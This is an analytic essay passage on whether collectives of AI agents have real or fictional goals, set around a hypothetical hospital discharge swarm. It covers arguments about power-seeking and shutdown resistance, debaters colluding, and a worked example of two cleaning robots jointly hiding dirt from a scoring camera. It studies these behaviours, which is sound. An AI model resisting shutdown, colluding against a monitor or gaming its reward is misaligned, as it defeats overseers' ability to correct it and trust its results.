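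*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) gives a precise version of the argument, which makes its assumptions easier to see. It models an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. A utility function *u* gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1. The value of a branch is the highest expected utility the agent can get from there on, and the agent always takes the branch with the highest value. Since we don't know what the agent wants, Tarsney draws *u* at random, without favouring any outcome. Roughly, something is a convergent goal if an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to pursue it.

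Suppose one branch leads only to outcome *x*, and another leaves *x*, *y* and *z* all open. The value of the second branch is the largest of *u*(*x*), *u*(*y*) and *u*(*z*), which can't be less than *u*(*x*) and is greater unless *x* is the best of the three. If there are no ties, the agent will strictly prefer to keep its options open two times out of three, and it loses nothing by keeping them open in the remaining case.

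This works because a single function governs every choice. Tarsney's agent ranks the branches in the same way whatever else is on offer and whatever it has done before. A group may have no such ranking. Suppose three agents vote on which ward to clear first:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Medical | Surgical | Maternity |
| B | Surgical | Maternity | Medical |
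| C | Maternity | Medical | Surgical |

Most of the panel's agents prefer the medical ward to the surgical ward, most prefer surgical to maternity, and most prefer maternity to medical. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the medical ward's utility would have to be higher than itself. If the agents vote on two wards at a time, the result depends on the order of the votes. We can't predict what this panel would do with more power by asking what would serve its goal, because it has no consistent goal. A group with a procedure for correcting such conflicts might avoid this problem, which is part of what realists claim for well-organised groups.

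A stable target does not by itself make a system seek resources or resist interference either. The system also needs some way of choosing actions for their later effects. A thermostat reliably keeps a room at 20 degrees, but it does nothing to stop anyone from unplugging it, because nothing in it represents the plug or what would happen to the temperature without power. Critch's competitive pressure is similar. It pushes companies towards faster production, but it is the companies that can anticipate a new regulation and may lobby against it.

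This limits what the fictionalist gains. Even if the hospital group has no goal, each discharge agent has a task that it can't finish if somebody switches it off. If instrumental convergence holds for single systems, each agent will protect itself, and the group will be hard to shut down. But a group acting on a goal of its own should be willing to sacrifice members whenever that helps, unlike a group of agents that each protect themselves. Managers who expected a group with its own goal might watch for agents shutting each other down to keep the system running, which they would have little reason to expect from self-protecting agents.

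The convergence argument is also contested for single agents. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad points out that Bostrom's thesis combines the claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals with the claim that agents are likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Predicting a catastrophe requires the further claim that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that the claim that AI systems will resist shutdown needs substantial extra assumptions.

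Others accept part of the thesis but limit what it predicts. According to *The Veto Variable*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that randomly chosen desires only bias an agent towards certain choices and don't guarantee them. The paper defends convergence by another route, but concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to make a prediction. Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but proves that one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. He expects the idea to be most predictive for agents with a chance of gaining near-absolute power, and the hospital swarm has no such chance.

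If fictionalism blocks this argument for groups, it removes an already uncertain reason for concern. That still helps the ward manager, who would otherwise have to prepare for behaviour that nobody has seen.

### Which fictions support predictions

Whether fictionalism blocks the argument depends on what kind of fiction the group's goal is. If the goal is an expressive fiction, "the swarm wants empty beds" is a figure of speech that implies nothing about what the agents will do next month, so it gives no reason to expect the group to defend its access to the booking system.

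When a group's goal is a pragmatic fiction, the prediction applies to whoever represents the group. If a scheduling agent represents it, any tendency to resist interference would be the scheduler's. The hospital would then have a familiar problem with a single AI system, made worse by the number of agents the scheduler directs.

A theoretical fiction's success so far seems to justify relying on it further. The manager might reason that the swarm has behaved for six months as if it wanted empty beds, so it will probably behave that way when she tries to turn it off.

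But descriptions that fit past behaviour well can lead to very different predictions about new conditions. Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. During training, "it wants to open chests" would have been a natural description and would have predicted the agent's behaviour well, but so would "it wants to collect keys". The two descriptions led to different predictions only in a new environment with plenty of keys, where the agent collected the keys and ignored the chests.

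The same could happen in the hospital. "The swarm wants empty beds" and "the swarm wants short stays" may fit six months of records equally well. If the hospital opens a new ward with 20 empty beds, the first description suggests that discharges will slow down, and the second suggests that they will continue as before. Or the agents may have been copying one another's decisions, and early discharge happened to spread. In that case, they might start keeping patients too long if a few influential agents did so first. The manager can't yet use any of these three descriptions to predict what will happen when she tries to switch the swarm off, because the records contain nothing like that.

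To extend the prediction, she would need to know what produces the pattern. If the agents share a log that lists the number of free beds as a target, and they plan ahead to meet it, she has some reason to expect them to work around new obstacles. If the pattern comes from copying, she has much less reason to expect this. In either case, the evidence is about the mechanism, and a fictionalist can use it too.

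Thorstad expects this kind of mistake to become less common as training covers more situations. GPT-4o, an older language model, told him that collecting keys and ignoring chests would defeat the purpose of the game. This answer is weak evidence about how a model would behave, because a model can explain why a strategy is bad and still follow it. It is even weaker evidence about groups, because a group may produce a bad outcome without any member choosing a bad strategy.

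Moen's political party, which denied a fact that all its members believed, gives another reason for caution about theoretical fictions. A group can only defend itself against a threat it has in some sense noticed. List and Pettit treat members as a group's "eyes and ears", but if an agent learns of a planned shutdown and has its own reasons to keep quiet, the group may do nothing, even if it has reliably emptied beds in the past.

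Realists need this evidence too. Suppose the hospital swarm does have a motivational state that cannot be reduced to the states of its members. That state might be short-lived or apply only to wards the agents have dealt with before. The managers could know that the goal is real without knowing how stable it is. So although fictionalism gives people a reason not to infer power-seeking from goal talk alone, realists should be almost as reluctant to make that inference.

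### The parity objection

The argument that groups are harmless because their goals are fictions would also apply to any single system whose goals are fictions. Many people think language models are such systems. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) takes up a fictionalist approach to chatbots and opens with bots that spread disinformation and provide vital health information. On another as-if view, a chatbot plays a character, and any goals belong to the character. Either view, combined with this argument, would imply that no chatbot is ever misaligned. But an AI agent playing a thief can still empty someone's bank account. If the argument fails for single systems, anyone who applies it to groups needs to explain why groups are different.

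The fictionalist can reply that members are real agents and groups are not. Moen's argument already exempts individual people, because he contrasts committee members with neurons. A fictionalist about AI could likewise keep the usual concerns about single models and deny only that a group adds another agent to worry about. This reply works well for human committees, since nobody seriously doubts that their members want things.

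The assumption that a group's members have real goals is less secure when the members are AIs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They argue that the models satisfy key conditions in several philosophical theories of representation, and they treat dispositions to act as a separate question. The fictionalist needs the models to have both representations and dispositions to act, because something that represents the ward but isn't disposed to do anything about it does not have a goal. If the models lack either, then the members have no real goals, just as the fictionalist says of the group.

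A fictionalist could instead rely on interpretivism to show that the members have goals. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) discusses this approach. It starts from the view that language models, like photocopiers or printing presses, pass on information but create nothing new, and treats cases where a model seems to refer to something new as a challenge to that view. For an interpretivist, such cases can support ascribing attitudes to the model, whether or not it has a matching inner state or is conscious. But the hospital swarm may show an equally reliable pattern, and a fictionalist who accepts the pattern as enough to ascribe goals to a chatbot has to explain why it is not enough for the swarm.

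Parsimony is the obvious explanation, since members' goals can make a group's goals redundant, while nothing inside a language model need do the same to the model's own goals. This seems reasonable when two agents are pushing for early discharges. It is less convincing for the processes Critch describes, where one can replace the members and get the same result. In those cases the members' goals explain who did what, but the roles and the competition between them explain why different members would have produced the same result.

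Even where the reply succeeds, it may not reassure anyone. Tracing a group's behaviour to its members helps if some of them have harmful goals, because the hospital can then retrain or remove those members. But in the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, each AI system does what its specification requires. The fictionalist would find that the systems' real goals all seem acceptable, and the harm would be no smaller.

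It is also unclear what counts as a member. Tarsney notes that language models aren't particularly agentic on their own, but become more so inside a larger program that prompts the model for a plan, carries it out and reports back on the results. Suppose the hospital buys a discharge agent that calls the same model once to plan, once to check the plan and once to write the order. The agent could be one member with a real goal or a group of three with a fictional one. With people, we can usually count bodies, but here the answer depends on how an engineer divided the software. If the supplier relabelled the three calls as separate agents and changed nothing else, every patient would go home on the same day as before, but a fictionalist might have to say that the goal had stopped being real.

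## Formal tests of whether a group behaves as one goal-directed agent

If relabelling the software can turn one discharge agent into three, counting agents is a poor way to tell whether the hospital's system has a goal. A better test may be whether treating the whole system as one agent predicts what it does. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Sebastian Weichwald and Lewis Hammond develop this idea mathematically. They count a group as a collective agent when a simpler model that replaces the members with one rational agent correctly predicts the group's behaviour.

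The predictions also have to hold when somebody intervenes. The hospital's records fit both "the swarm wants empty beds" and "the swarm wants short stays" equally well, but opening a new ward could distinguish them. Like interpretivists, Jørgensen and colleagues look only at behaviour, and they don't claim to capture everything philosophers mean by agency.

### Agents and non-trivial agents

The mathematics separates individual events from the rules that produce them. A discharge agent sending a particular patient home on Tuesday is an event. The agent's policy, which is how it decides for each possible set of records, is a rule, and so is the fact that a discharge frees a bed. A policy can change when other rules change. If the hospital starts closing every bed that a patient leaves, an agent that was discharging people early to free beds may stop once it learns of the change.

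The definition of an agent has four ingredients:

- The context *c* is a full list of the rules other than the decider's own policy.
- The utility function *U* assigns a number to each way things could turn out.
- The rationality relation *R* gives, for each context, the set *R*(*c*) of policies that a rational decider with utility *U* could adopt. Usually these are the best responses, the policies that make the expected value of *U* as high as possible given *c*.
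- The function *f* gives the policy *f*(*c*) that the decider really does adopt.

A decider is an agent relative to *R* and *U* if *f*(*c*) is in *R*(*c*) for every context *c*. This means that, whatever the other rules are, the decider does something that a rational decider with utility *U* could do.

This definition counts too many things as agents unless we restrict *U*. If *U* is 5 whatever happens, every policy has the same expected utility, so every policy is a best response and even a door counts as an agent. This description fits anything the door might do, so it predicts nothing. Researchers who try to infer reward functions from behaviour have long known about this problem.

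Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two contexts, meaning that for some *c* and *c*′, the probabilities of its actions given its inputs differ between *f*(*c*) and *f*(*c*′). A door fails this condition. A script that always follows the same instructions also fails, even if those instructions specify different actions for different patients, because the policy itself must change.

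The condition is weaker than it sounds, because anything whose rule changes for any reason is a non-trivial agent relative to a constant utility. Calling a group an agent is informative only if we also choose a utility that rules out some behaviour, as "more free beds are better" does.

### From many members to one agent

To apply the definition to a group, we need two models. The detailed model includes every member. The simple model has fewer variables, and a single decision takes the place of the members' decisions. Two translations connect them: τ (tau) turns events in the detailed model into events in the simple one, and ω (omega) does the same for interventions. The simple model is a mechanized abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention *y* that ω can translate,

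P(τ(*V*) after *y*) = P(*V*\* after ω(*y*)),

where *V* stands for the events in the detailed model and *V*\* for those in the simple one. Someone could intervene in the detailed model and then translate the outcome, or could translate the intervention first and let the simple model predict the outcome. The two routes must give the same probabilities. They must also agree when nobody intervenes, and if the detailed model could settle in several different ways, the simple model has to allow all of them.

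The abstraction is strong if every setting of the rules in the simple model corresponds to some possible intervention on the detailed one. Without this requirement, the simple model could describe situations that no change to the real group would produce, so nobody could test its predictions about them.

### The actor and the critic

The main example is a common design in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. A critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor picks the action with the highest estimate. If *R* now stands for the reward and *Y* for the critic's estimate for the chosen action, the critic's utility is −(*R* − *Y*)², which is highest when the estimate is accurate. The actor's utility is *Y*, so neither of them has the reward as its utility.

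*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) discusses this actor-critic design because of a puzzle raised by Paul Christiano. An actor-critic system tries to bring about states with high rewards, but if we draw a plausible-looking diagram in which only the critic is an agent, the standard analysis implies that the system has no incentive to influence the world. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a coarser diagram with one agent would also be accurate, and Jørgensen and colleagues proved it.

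Suppose two states have rewards of 0 and 1. The first action has a 0.2 chance of leading to the rewarded state, and the second has a 0.7 chance. The critic learns the expected rewards, which are 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the first action and 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for the second. The actor picks the second action. If the first action's chance then rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the critic's estimates become 0.9 and 0.7, and the actor switches to the first action.

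| | Chances of reaching the original rewarded state | Critic's estimates | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original situation | 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.2 and 0.7 | Second action |
| First action improves | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.9 and 0.7 | First action |
| The two states swap rewards | 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.8 and 0.3 | First action |
| First action improves, but the critic cannot update | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.2 and 0.7 | Second action |

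In the first three rows, the pair acts as a single agent would if it cared only about the reward. This holds for any probabilities and rewards, because the critic's estimates always equal the expected rewards. A model with one reward-maximising agent is therefore a strong mechanized abstraction of the pair, and in this behavioural sense the pair has a goal that neither part has.

The last row is an addition to the published example. The simple model has no variable for the critic, so the proof covers changes to the chances and the rewards but not changes to the critic. If an engineer freezes the critic's estimates, the actor keeps relying on outdated estimates, and the pair stops pursuing the reward. A group can therefore pass or fail a perturbation test depending on what is perturbed. Interfering with the critic would be a better way to stop the pair than putting obstacles in front of the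 first action.

### When members do not add up to one agent

It would be useful to know in advance that some groups cannot become agents. Jørgensen and colleagues prove one result of this kind, their Proposition 16. Suppose that a simple model is a strong mechanized abstraction of the group, and that two conditions hold:

- The members whose decisions make up the group's decision never change their policies, whatever happens to the other rules.
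- The simple model keeps every difference between the inputs to those decisions.

The group is then not a non-trivial agent, whatever utility one suggests for it.

Because the abstraction is strong, some intervention on the real group can produce each context in the simple model. The members follow the same policies under all these interventions, so they respond to a given input with the same probabilities each time. The simple model doesn't merge any inputs, so its single agent also responds to a given input with the same probabilities in every context, which means the group's policy never changes.

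A model that merges different inputs could make a fixed policy look flexible. For example, a hospital's script might discharge patients the day after minor surgery and keep patients with pneumonia for a week. A model that records both groups only as "patients" would show slower discharges in winter, when pneumonia is more common. The hospital's system could then seem to have changed its policy, even though the script stayed the same.

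The result is less reassuring than it may seem, because a group whose members have fixed policies can still show outcome-directed behaviour. For example, a fixed policy can contain the instruction "if the front door is locked, try the side door". It is also unclear how the result applies to language models. A model's weights don't usually change while people are using it, but the model can read that a rule has changed and act differently. The proposition may apply if we treat what the model reads as an input to a fixed policy, but not if we treat it as setting the policy.

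Another way for a group to fall short of being one agent is more surprising. Suppose two members each choose 0 or 1 and both receive the same payoff:

| | Member 2 chooses 0 | Member 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Member 1 chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

A single agent making both choices would choose 1 twice, for a payoff of 2. Two separate members may get stuck choosing 0, since switching alone would reduce their shared payoff from 1 to 0. The detailed model with two members therefore has two stable results, while the simple model with one agent has only one. This means that the simple model is not a valid abstraction, and that members who share all their interests can still fail to be one agent.

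Whether the pair is a collective agent also depends on how its members reason. If each assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1, and the pair is a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues note that such differences in reasoning may be particularly relevant to AI, because AI agents may interact with copies of themselves or be able to inspect each other's parameters.

The example shows that engineers who train a group on a team reward, one number that scores the joint result, can't assume the group will behave like a single agent maximising it. It also shows that collective agency isn't always the danger. The members stuck at 0 and 0 do worse because they are not one agent, much like the two drivers who blocked the ambulance.

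Kenton and colleagues had already encountered a version of this difficulty with their algorithm, which uses experimental data about a system to work out which decisions belong to which agent. They considered a human and a robot with the same utility, where the robot has to learn what the human wants by observing her choices. The algorithm assigned all the decisions to one agent. They report this as an error, which occurs because the case breaks one of the algorithm's assumptions.

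### Countries as agents in a simulated vote

Real groups will rarely match a simple model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close some simulated groups come. They created five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is her own country's pollution and *Q* is the world total. She benefits from some pollution at home, less and less as it increases, and suffers from pollution everywhere. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. Interventions reduce *a* for particular citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

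In the detailed model, the outcome is an equilibrium among the citizens of all the countries. The simple model has only five agents, the countries, each with a utility of the same form as a citizen's. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 sampled interventions to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. They then tested the simple model on 500 further interventions and compared it with a baseline that always predicts the outcome that would occur with no intervention.

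| Voting method | Error of the model with countries as agents | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method, citizens report their preferences, and payments give them a reason to report honestly. The country then chooses the pollution level with the highest total utility for its citizens. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as each citizen's utility, so the model with countries as agents is exactly right, and its small error comes from imperfect learning. Median voting doesn't guarantee this, but the model's error is still 88.6% lower than the baseline's.

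Under the random dictator method, one citizen of each country, drawn by lot, decides for everybody. The simple model, which treats these countries as agents, has an error 9.3% higher than the baseline's, partly because it has no information about who the dictator is. A country with a dictator can still behave coherently. After each draw, it acts on one person's preferences, and an observer who knew who that person was could predict its choice well. Moen treats this kind of case as a pragmatic fiction.

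Jørgensen and colleagues describe the simulation as a proof of concept and say they preferred simplicity to realism. The 500 test interventions were also the same kind as the 1,000 the network learned from. The low errors show that one can predict how a country will respond to another modest change in its citizens' tastes, but they don't show how it would respond to a different kind of intervention, like an attempt to abolish the vote.

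A more general limit is that the theory describes only equilibria, where each member's policy fits the others', and not how the members reach them. Programs that learn together can cycle indefinitely, each adapting to what the others did last time. If early discharges became common because the hospital's agents were still adjusting to one another, the theory could not describe the agents' behavior during that period.

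Jørgensen and colleagues propose experiments with language models but report none. One proposal concerns debate, a safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Debate stops working if the debaters collude, and Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like Proposition 16 could help rule out collusion. Proposition 16 itself would be difficult to use for this because it requires members whose policies never adapt, and developers may well train debaters to adapt to each other. Jørgensen and colleagues also propose looking for unintended shared goals in networks of language-model agents that communicate or share a memory, such as the hospital's system.

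### What measures for single systems add

Researchers have been working on how to detect goals in single systems for longer than in groups. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A mouse that has learned to go right for cheese fits this definition, because it will learn to go left if experimenters move the cheese. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe does not, since it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

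A thermostat fails this test because it would behave the same way if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. A program that has finished learning also usually fails, while the training process that produced it passes. Suppose the hospital's supplier retrains the agents every month and keeps whichever version frees the most beds. The agents alone might not count as pursuing free beds, but the agents and the supplier together would. The managers might then achieve more by talking to the supplier than by examining the agents.

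The managers could use the same definition to test the claim that the swarm is pursuing empty beds. They could run a simulation in which a discharge no longer frees a bed and the agents can find this out. If early discharges continue, the swarm is probably not pursuing empty beds, however well that description fitted the records.

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded measure, based on Dennett's idea that we may ascribe goals to a system when this helps us predict it. The measure is how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it optimises a given utility than by assuming that it acts at random. If a mouse with two options moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, assuming that it seeks cheese lets us predict its actions with an average log probability of −0.50. Random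 guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

A constant utility scores zero on this measure because assuming it predicts behaviour no better than chance, so the door does not count as goal-directed. A system also cannot score above zero for a result it has no influence over. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions, so a swarm of fifty agents could outscore a single agent just by making more decisions. A fair comparison between the two would have to correct for this.

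Failure is ambiguous too, because a system may miss a target through lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate ability from effort. Their score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance).

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from blocks. If random stacking gives 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 19 cm, and the model reaches 18 cm, its score is 3/4. To estimate these abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested each model separately on the smaller tasks involved, such as measuring a block with an inaccurate ruler. They tested eight models in early 2025, all now well out of date. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro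 wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once before moving on.

It would be harder to apply this measure to a group, because that requires estimating what the members could achieve together if they used all their abilities, which may be far more or far less than the sum of what each can do. The measure also covers only goals written into the prompt. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that models may have other goals from training, and the worry about AI collectives is mostly about goals that nobody wrote down.

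*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes, which are meant to detect information about a goal in a model's internal activity. The agent it examined coped well with changes to its environment that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour. Describing an agent as heading for a goal may therefore be accurate in most environments but fail when something else there resembles a goal.

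### Agency and the choice of frame

All of these tests require the person running them to make decisions. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is unavoidable. They use a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. They say that whether a system meets each condition depends on a further choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

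We have to decide where a system's boundary lies. In Niels Bohr's example, a stick in a person's hand could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include in the model, as Kenton and colleagues also found. Goals are even less fixed. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing that, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Whether a system adapts depends on what we count as a change, so a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive on some views but not others.

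Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument without a formal proof and leave open how to choose a frame. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticise the definition of MacDermott and colleagues in particular, and suggest modelling goal-directedness as something that emerges in systems of many agents.

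The argument that a goal depends on the observer's choices applies to single systems, including people, as much as to groups. A fictionalist who uses it to call collective goals fictions would have to say the same of a person's goals. Observers who make the same choices will still get the same test result, just as observers who use the same frame of reference measure the same speed. Once the managers have settled what belongs to the swarm, which results interest them and which changes they will make, whether early discharges resume is not up to them.

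Where evaluators draw the boundary of the agent can still mislead them. Each discharge agent may look harmless when considered separately, but the same behaviour may look like the pursuit of empty beds when the boundary includes all the agents and their shared log. It would be sensible to try several boundaries and give more weight to one that still yields good predictions after new interventions.

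### What realists and fictionalists can still dispute

Even if the hospital's swarm passes all of these tests for the goal of empty beds, realists and fictionalists could accept the results and still disagree about whether it literally has that goal.

The examples don't clearly favour either side. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method, a country fits the model of a single agent perfectly because its utility is the sum of its citizens' utilities. This is close to what fictionalists say about groups. The actor and critic example seems to favour the realist more, since the pair maximises the reward although neither part does. But the actor's utility, the critic's utility and the connection between them fully explain what the pair does.

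An explanation like this is available for every group that passes the test of Jørgensen and colleagues, because a group passes only if the simple model makes the same predictions as a detailed model of its members. If we accept Moen's principle that a group is not an agent when its members explain what it does, passing the test can never establish that a group is an agent. Realists can answer that, besides the members' goals, the detailed model contains the voting rule, or the wire from critic to actor, and that the result may depend more on these than on what any member wants. They can also appeal to the comparison with a person's neurons, which Moen rejects.

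The dispute may still affect where people look first. To find out why patients are going home early, a fictionalist will start with what each agent is trying to do, while a realist will start with whatever connects the agents. In the actor and critic example, someone who examined only the actor would miss that its choices follow the reward.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about a goal. Suppose the managers find such a mechanism in the shared log, where one entry gives the target number of free beds. They lower the target from 12 to 4, and the early discharges stop. A realist could say that the managers have found the swarm's motivational state. A fictionalist could say that the entry is like a notice on a staffroom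 wall, which has an effect only because each staff member reads and follows it. Both would have expected the discharges to stop, so the experiment does not decide between them.

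## How engineers use goal talk in multi-agent reinforcement learning and swarm robotics

The managers could lower the hospital's target for free beds because somebody had put it in a log that every agent read. Engineers often say that a team of machines has a goal even when none of the machines stores anything like such a target. In reinforcement learning, the team's goal is normally a number that the training software calculates. In swarm robotics, where engineers build large groups of simple robots with no central controller, the goal is often just the designer's description of what the group should end up doing.

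### One reward for the whole team

Researchers who train cooperating agents usually describe the task as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it by the following parts:

- A set of agents, each with its own possible actions.
- A set of states the world can be in, with the probability of each next state given the current one and what all the agents do.
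- The observations each agent can receive, with their probabilities.
- A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*), which gives a single number for the state *s* and the joint action *a*, meaning everything the agents do at that step.
- A number of steps after which the task ends, or a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

A solution gives each agent a policy, a rule for choosing its next action based on its own past observations and actions. The best solution is the set of policies with the highest expected value of *R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …, where *R*₀ is the reward at the first step, *R*₁ the reward at the second, and so on. The task is cooperative because all the agents share one team reward.

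A policy does not take the reward *R* as an input. An agent in a trained team may never receive *R* or be able to calculate it, and its policy may contain nothing about the other agents.

Searching for the best set of policies is hard because there are so many combinations. Suppose each of two agents has two possible actions and gets one of two observations at each of four steps. By Amato's rough count, each agent has 65,536 possible policies, so the pair has more than four billion combinations. Engineers therefore often use centralized training for decentralized execution. During training, usually in a simulation, the software can use information that no agent will have later, such as the true state of the world or the other agents' policies. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a set of test battles based on the computer game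 StarCraft II, uses this arrangement.

*GARDEN* (2026), a paper on designing rewards for such teams, says that the reward function "specifies what the team should achieve". Strictly, it specifies this to the training software, and engineers could delete it after training without changing how the agents behave. On List and Pettit's definition, a team has a goal only if it has a motivational state, and a function that no longer runs can't be one. The trained policies may contain something that plays this role, but the task definition doesn't require it.

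### Working out who earned the reward

A single team reward makes learning difficult because, as *Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, every agent receives the same reward whether or not its own actions helped. If one of fifty robots stands still while the others do the task well, the reward is still high, and training may reinforce standing still. Engineers call this the credit assignment problem.

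One remedy is the difference reward, which for agent *j* is

*D*ⱼ = *G*(everything the team did) − *G*(the same without agent *j*'s contribution),

where *G* is the team reward. If a team collects 40 items and would have collected 37 without robot 5, then robot 5 gets 3.

Another is value decomposition. The training software estimates *Q*(*h*, *a*), the total reward to expect if agents with histories *h* take the joint action *a*. In the simplest version, it assumes that this estimate is a sum with one term for each agent:

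*Q*(*h*, *a*) ≈ *Q*₁(*h*₁, *a*₁) + *Q*₂(*h*₂, *a*₂) + … + *Q*ₙ(*h*ₙ, *a*ₙ).

Value-decomposition networks give each agent its own function for scoring actions, and training adjusts these functions until the sum of their scores matches the rewards the team gets. Each agent then keeps its own function and always takes the action with the highest score. QMIX, a more flexible method, replaces the sum with a learned function that never decreases when one agent's score rises. The agents don't need this combining function after training.

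Amato points out that an agent's own term is not an estimate of any particular expected reward, because only the combination of the agents' terms has to be correct. So even when a robot contains a number that it always maximises, that number need not measure how well the team is doing.

These methods also differ in whether they change the team's task. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), value decomposition can improve credit assignment without changing the reward, while learned difference rewards and rewards tailored to each agent may change it. Engineers who use these rewards could train the team for a different task while believing they have only made learning faster.

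### Two cleaning robots and a camera

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) retells a well-known 2016 thought experiment by Dario Amodei and colleagues, in which engineers reward a cleaning robot for not seeing any mess, and it closes its cameras. That robot can do this alone, but the reward hacking in the imaginary example below takes two robots.

Robots A and B clean a floor, and a camera on the wall scores the result. A can either clean or push the dirt into a corner. B can either clean or park in front of that corner.

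| A | B | Team reward | Tiles really cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans | Cleans | 4 | 8 |
| Pushes dirt | Cleans | 3 | 4 |
| Cleans | Parks | 2 | 4 |
| Pushes dirt | Parks | 9 | 0 |

Neither robot can hide dirt alone. A has to push the dirt into the corner, and B has to park in front of it to block the camera's view.

When both robots clean, or when A pushes and B parks, a change by either robot alone would lower the reward to 3 or 2. The task therefore has two equilibria, like the earlier game in which two members with a shared payoff could get stuck at the worse result. Here, though, the owner of the floor would choose the equilibrium with the lower payoff. Software that optimises the robots' actions jointly will compare all four combinations and pick the one that scores 9, in which A pushes, B parks and no tile gets cleaned.

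Value decomposition gets there too. If the robots try all four combinations equally often, these are the numbers whose sums come closest to the rewards:

| | Cleans | Other action |
|---|---|---|
| A's numbers | 1 | 4 (pushes dirt) |
| B's numbers | 1 | 3 (parks) |

The sums are 2, 5, 4 and 7, in the order of the first table, and each differs from the actual reward by 2. No choice of numbers for A and B would give sums that match all four rewards, because A's better action depends on what B does. But A will push because 4 is more than 1, and B will park because 3 is more than 1. Adding ten to both of A's numbers and subtracting ten from both of B's would leave the sums and the robots' behaviour unchanged.

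An inspector who examined A after training would find a score of 4 for pushing and 1 for cleaning, but nothing about a camera, a hidden corner or a reward of 9. Real robots with large neural networks might represent much more than this, but the floor could stay dirty even if they didn't.

Better credit assignment doesn't help if the team reward is wrong. Suppose the engineers calculate each robot's difference reward by taking the team's score and subtracting what it would have been if that robot had cleaned instead. When A pushes and B parks, A gets 9 − 2 = 7 and B gets 9 − 3 = 6, so both receive a large positive reward for what they did. If the team reward had counted clean tiles, each would have got 0 − 4 = −4.

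Which equilibrium the robots reach can also depend on how often they choose each action at the start. Suppose each robot learns separately, by comparing the average reward from its two actions. Pushing earns A more reward than cleaning only if B parks more than an eighth of the time, and parking earns B more than cleaning only if A pushes more than a quarter of the time. Robots that nearly always clean will therefore keep cleaning, while robots that start by choosing at random will learn to hide dirt. If engineers tested either of the robots that hide dirt with a partner that always cleans, they would see a reward of 3 or 2 instead of 4, and might conclude that the robot was a slightly ineffective cleaner.

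A fictionalist can say that "the team wants a high camera score" is only a useful way of speaking. That is plainly right in this example, because only the training software represents the score. But the owner still has a dirty floor, and the members' own preferences don't explain why, unless we count two small tables of numbers as preferences.

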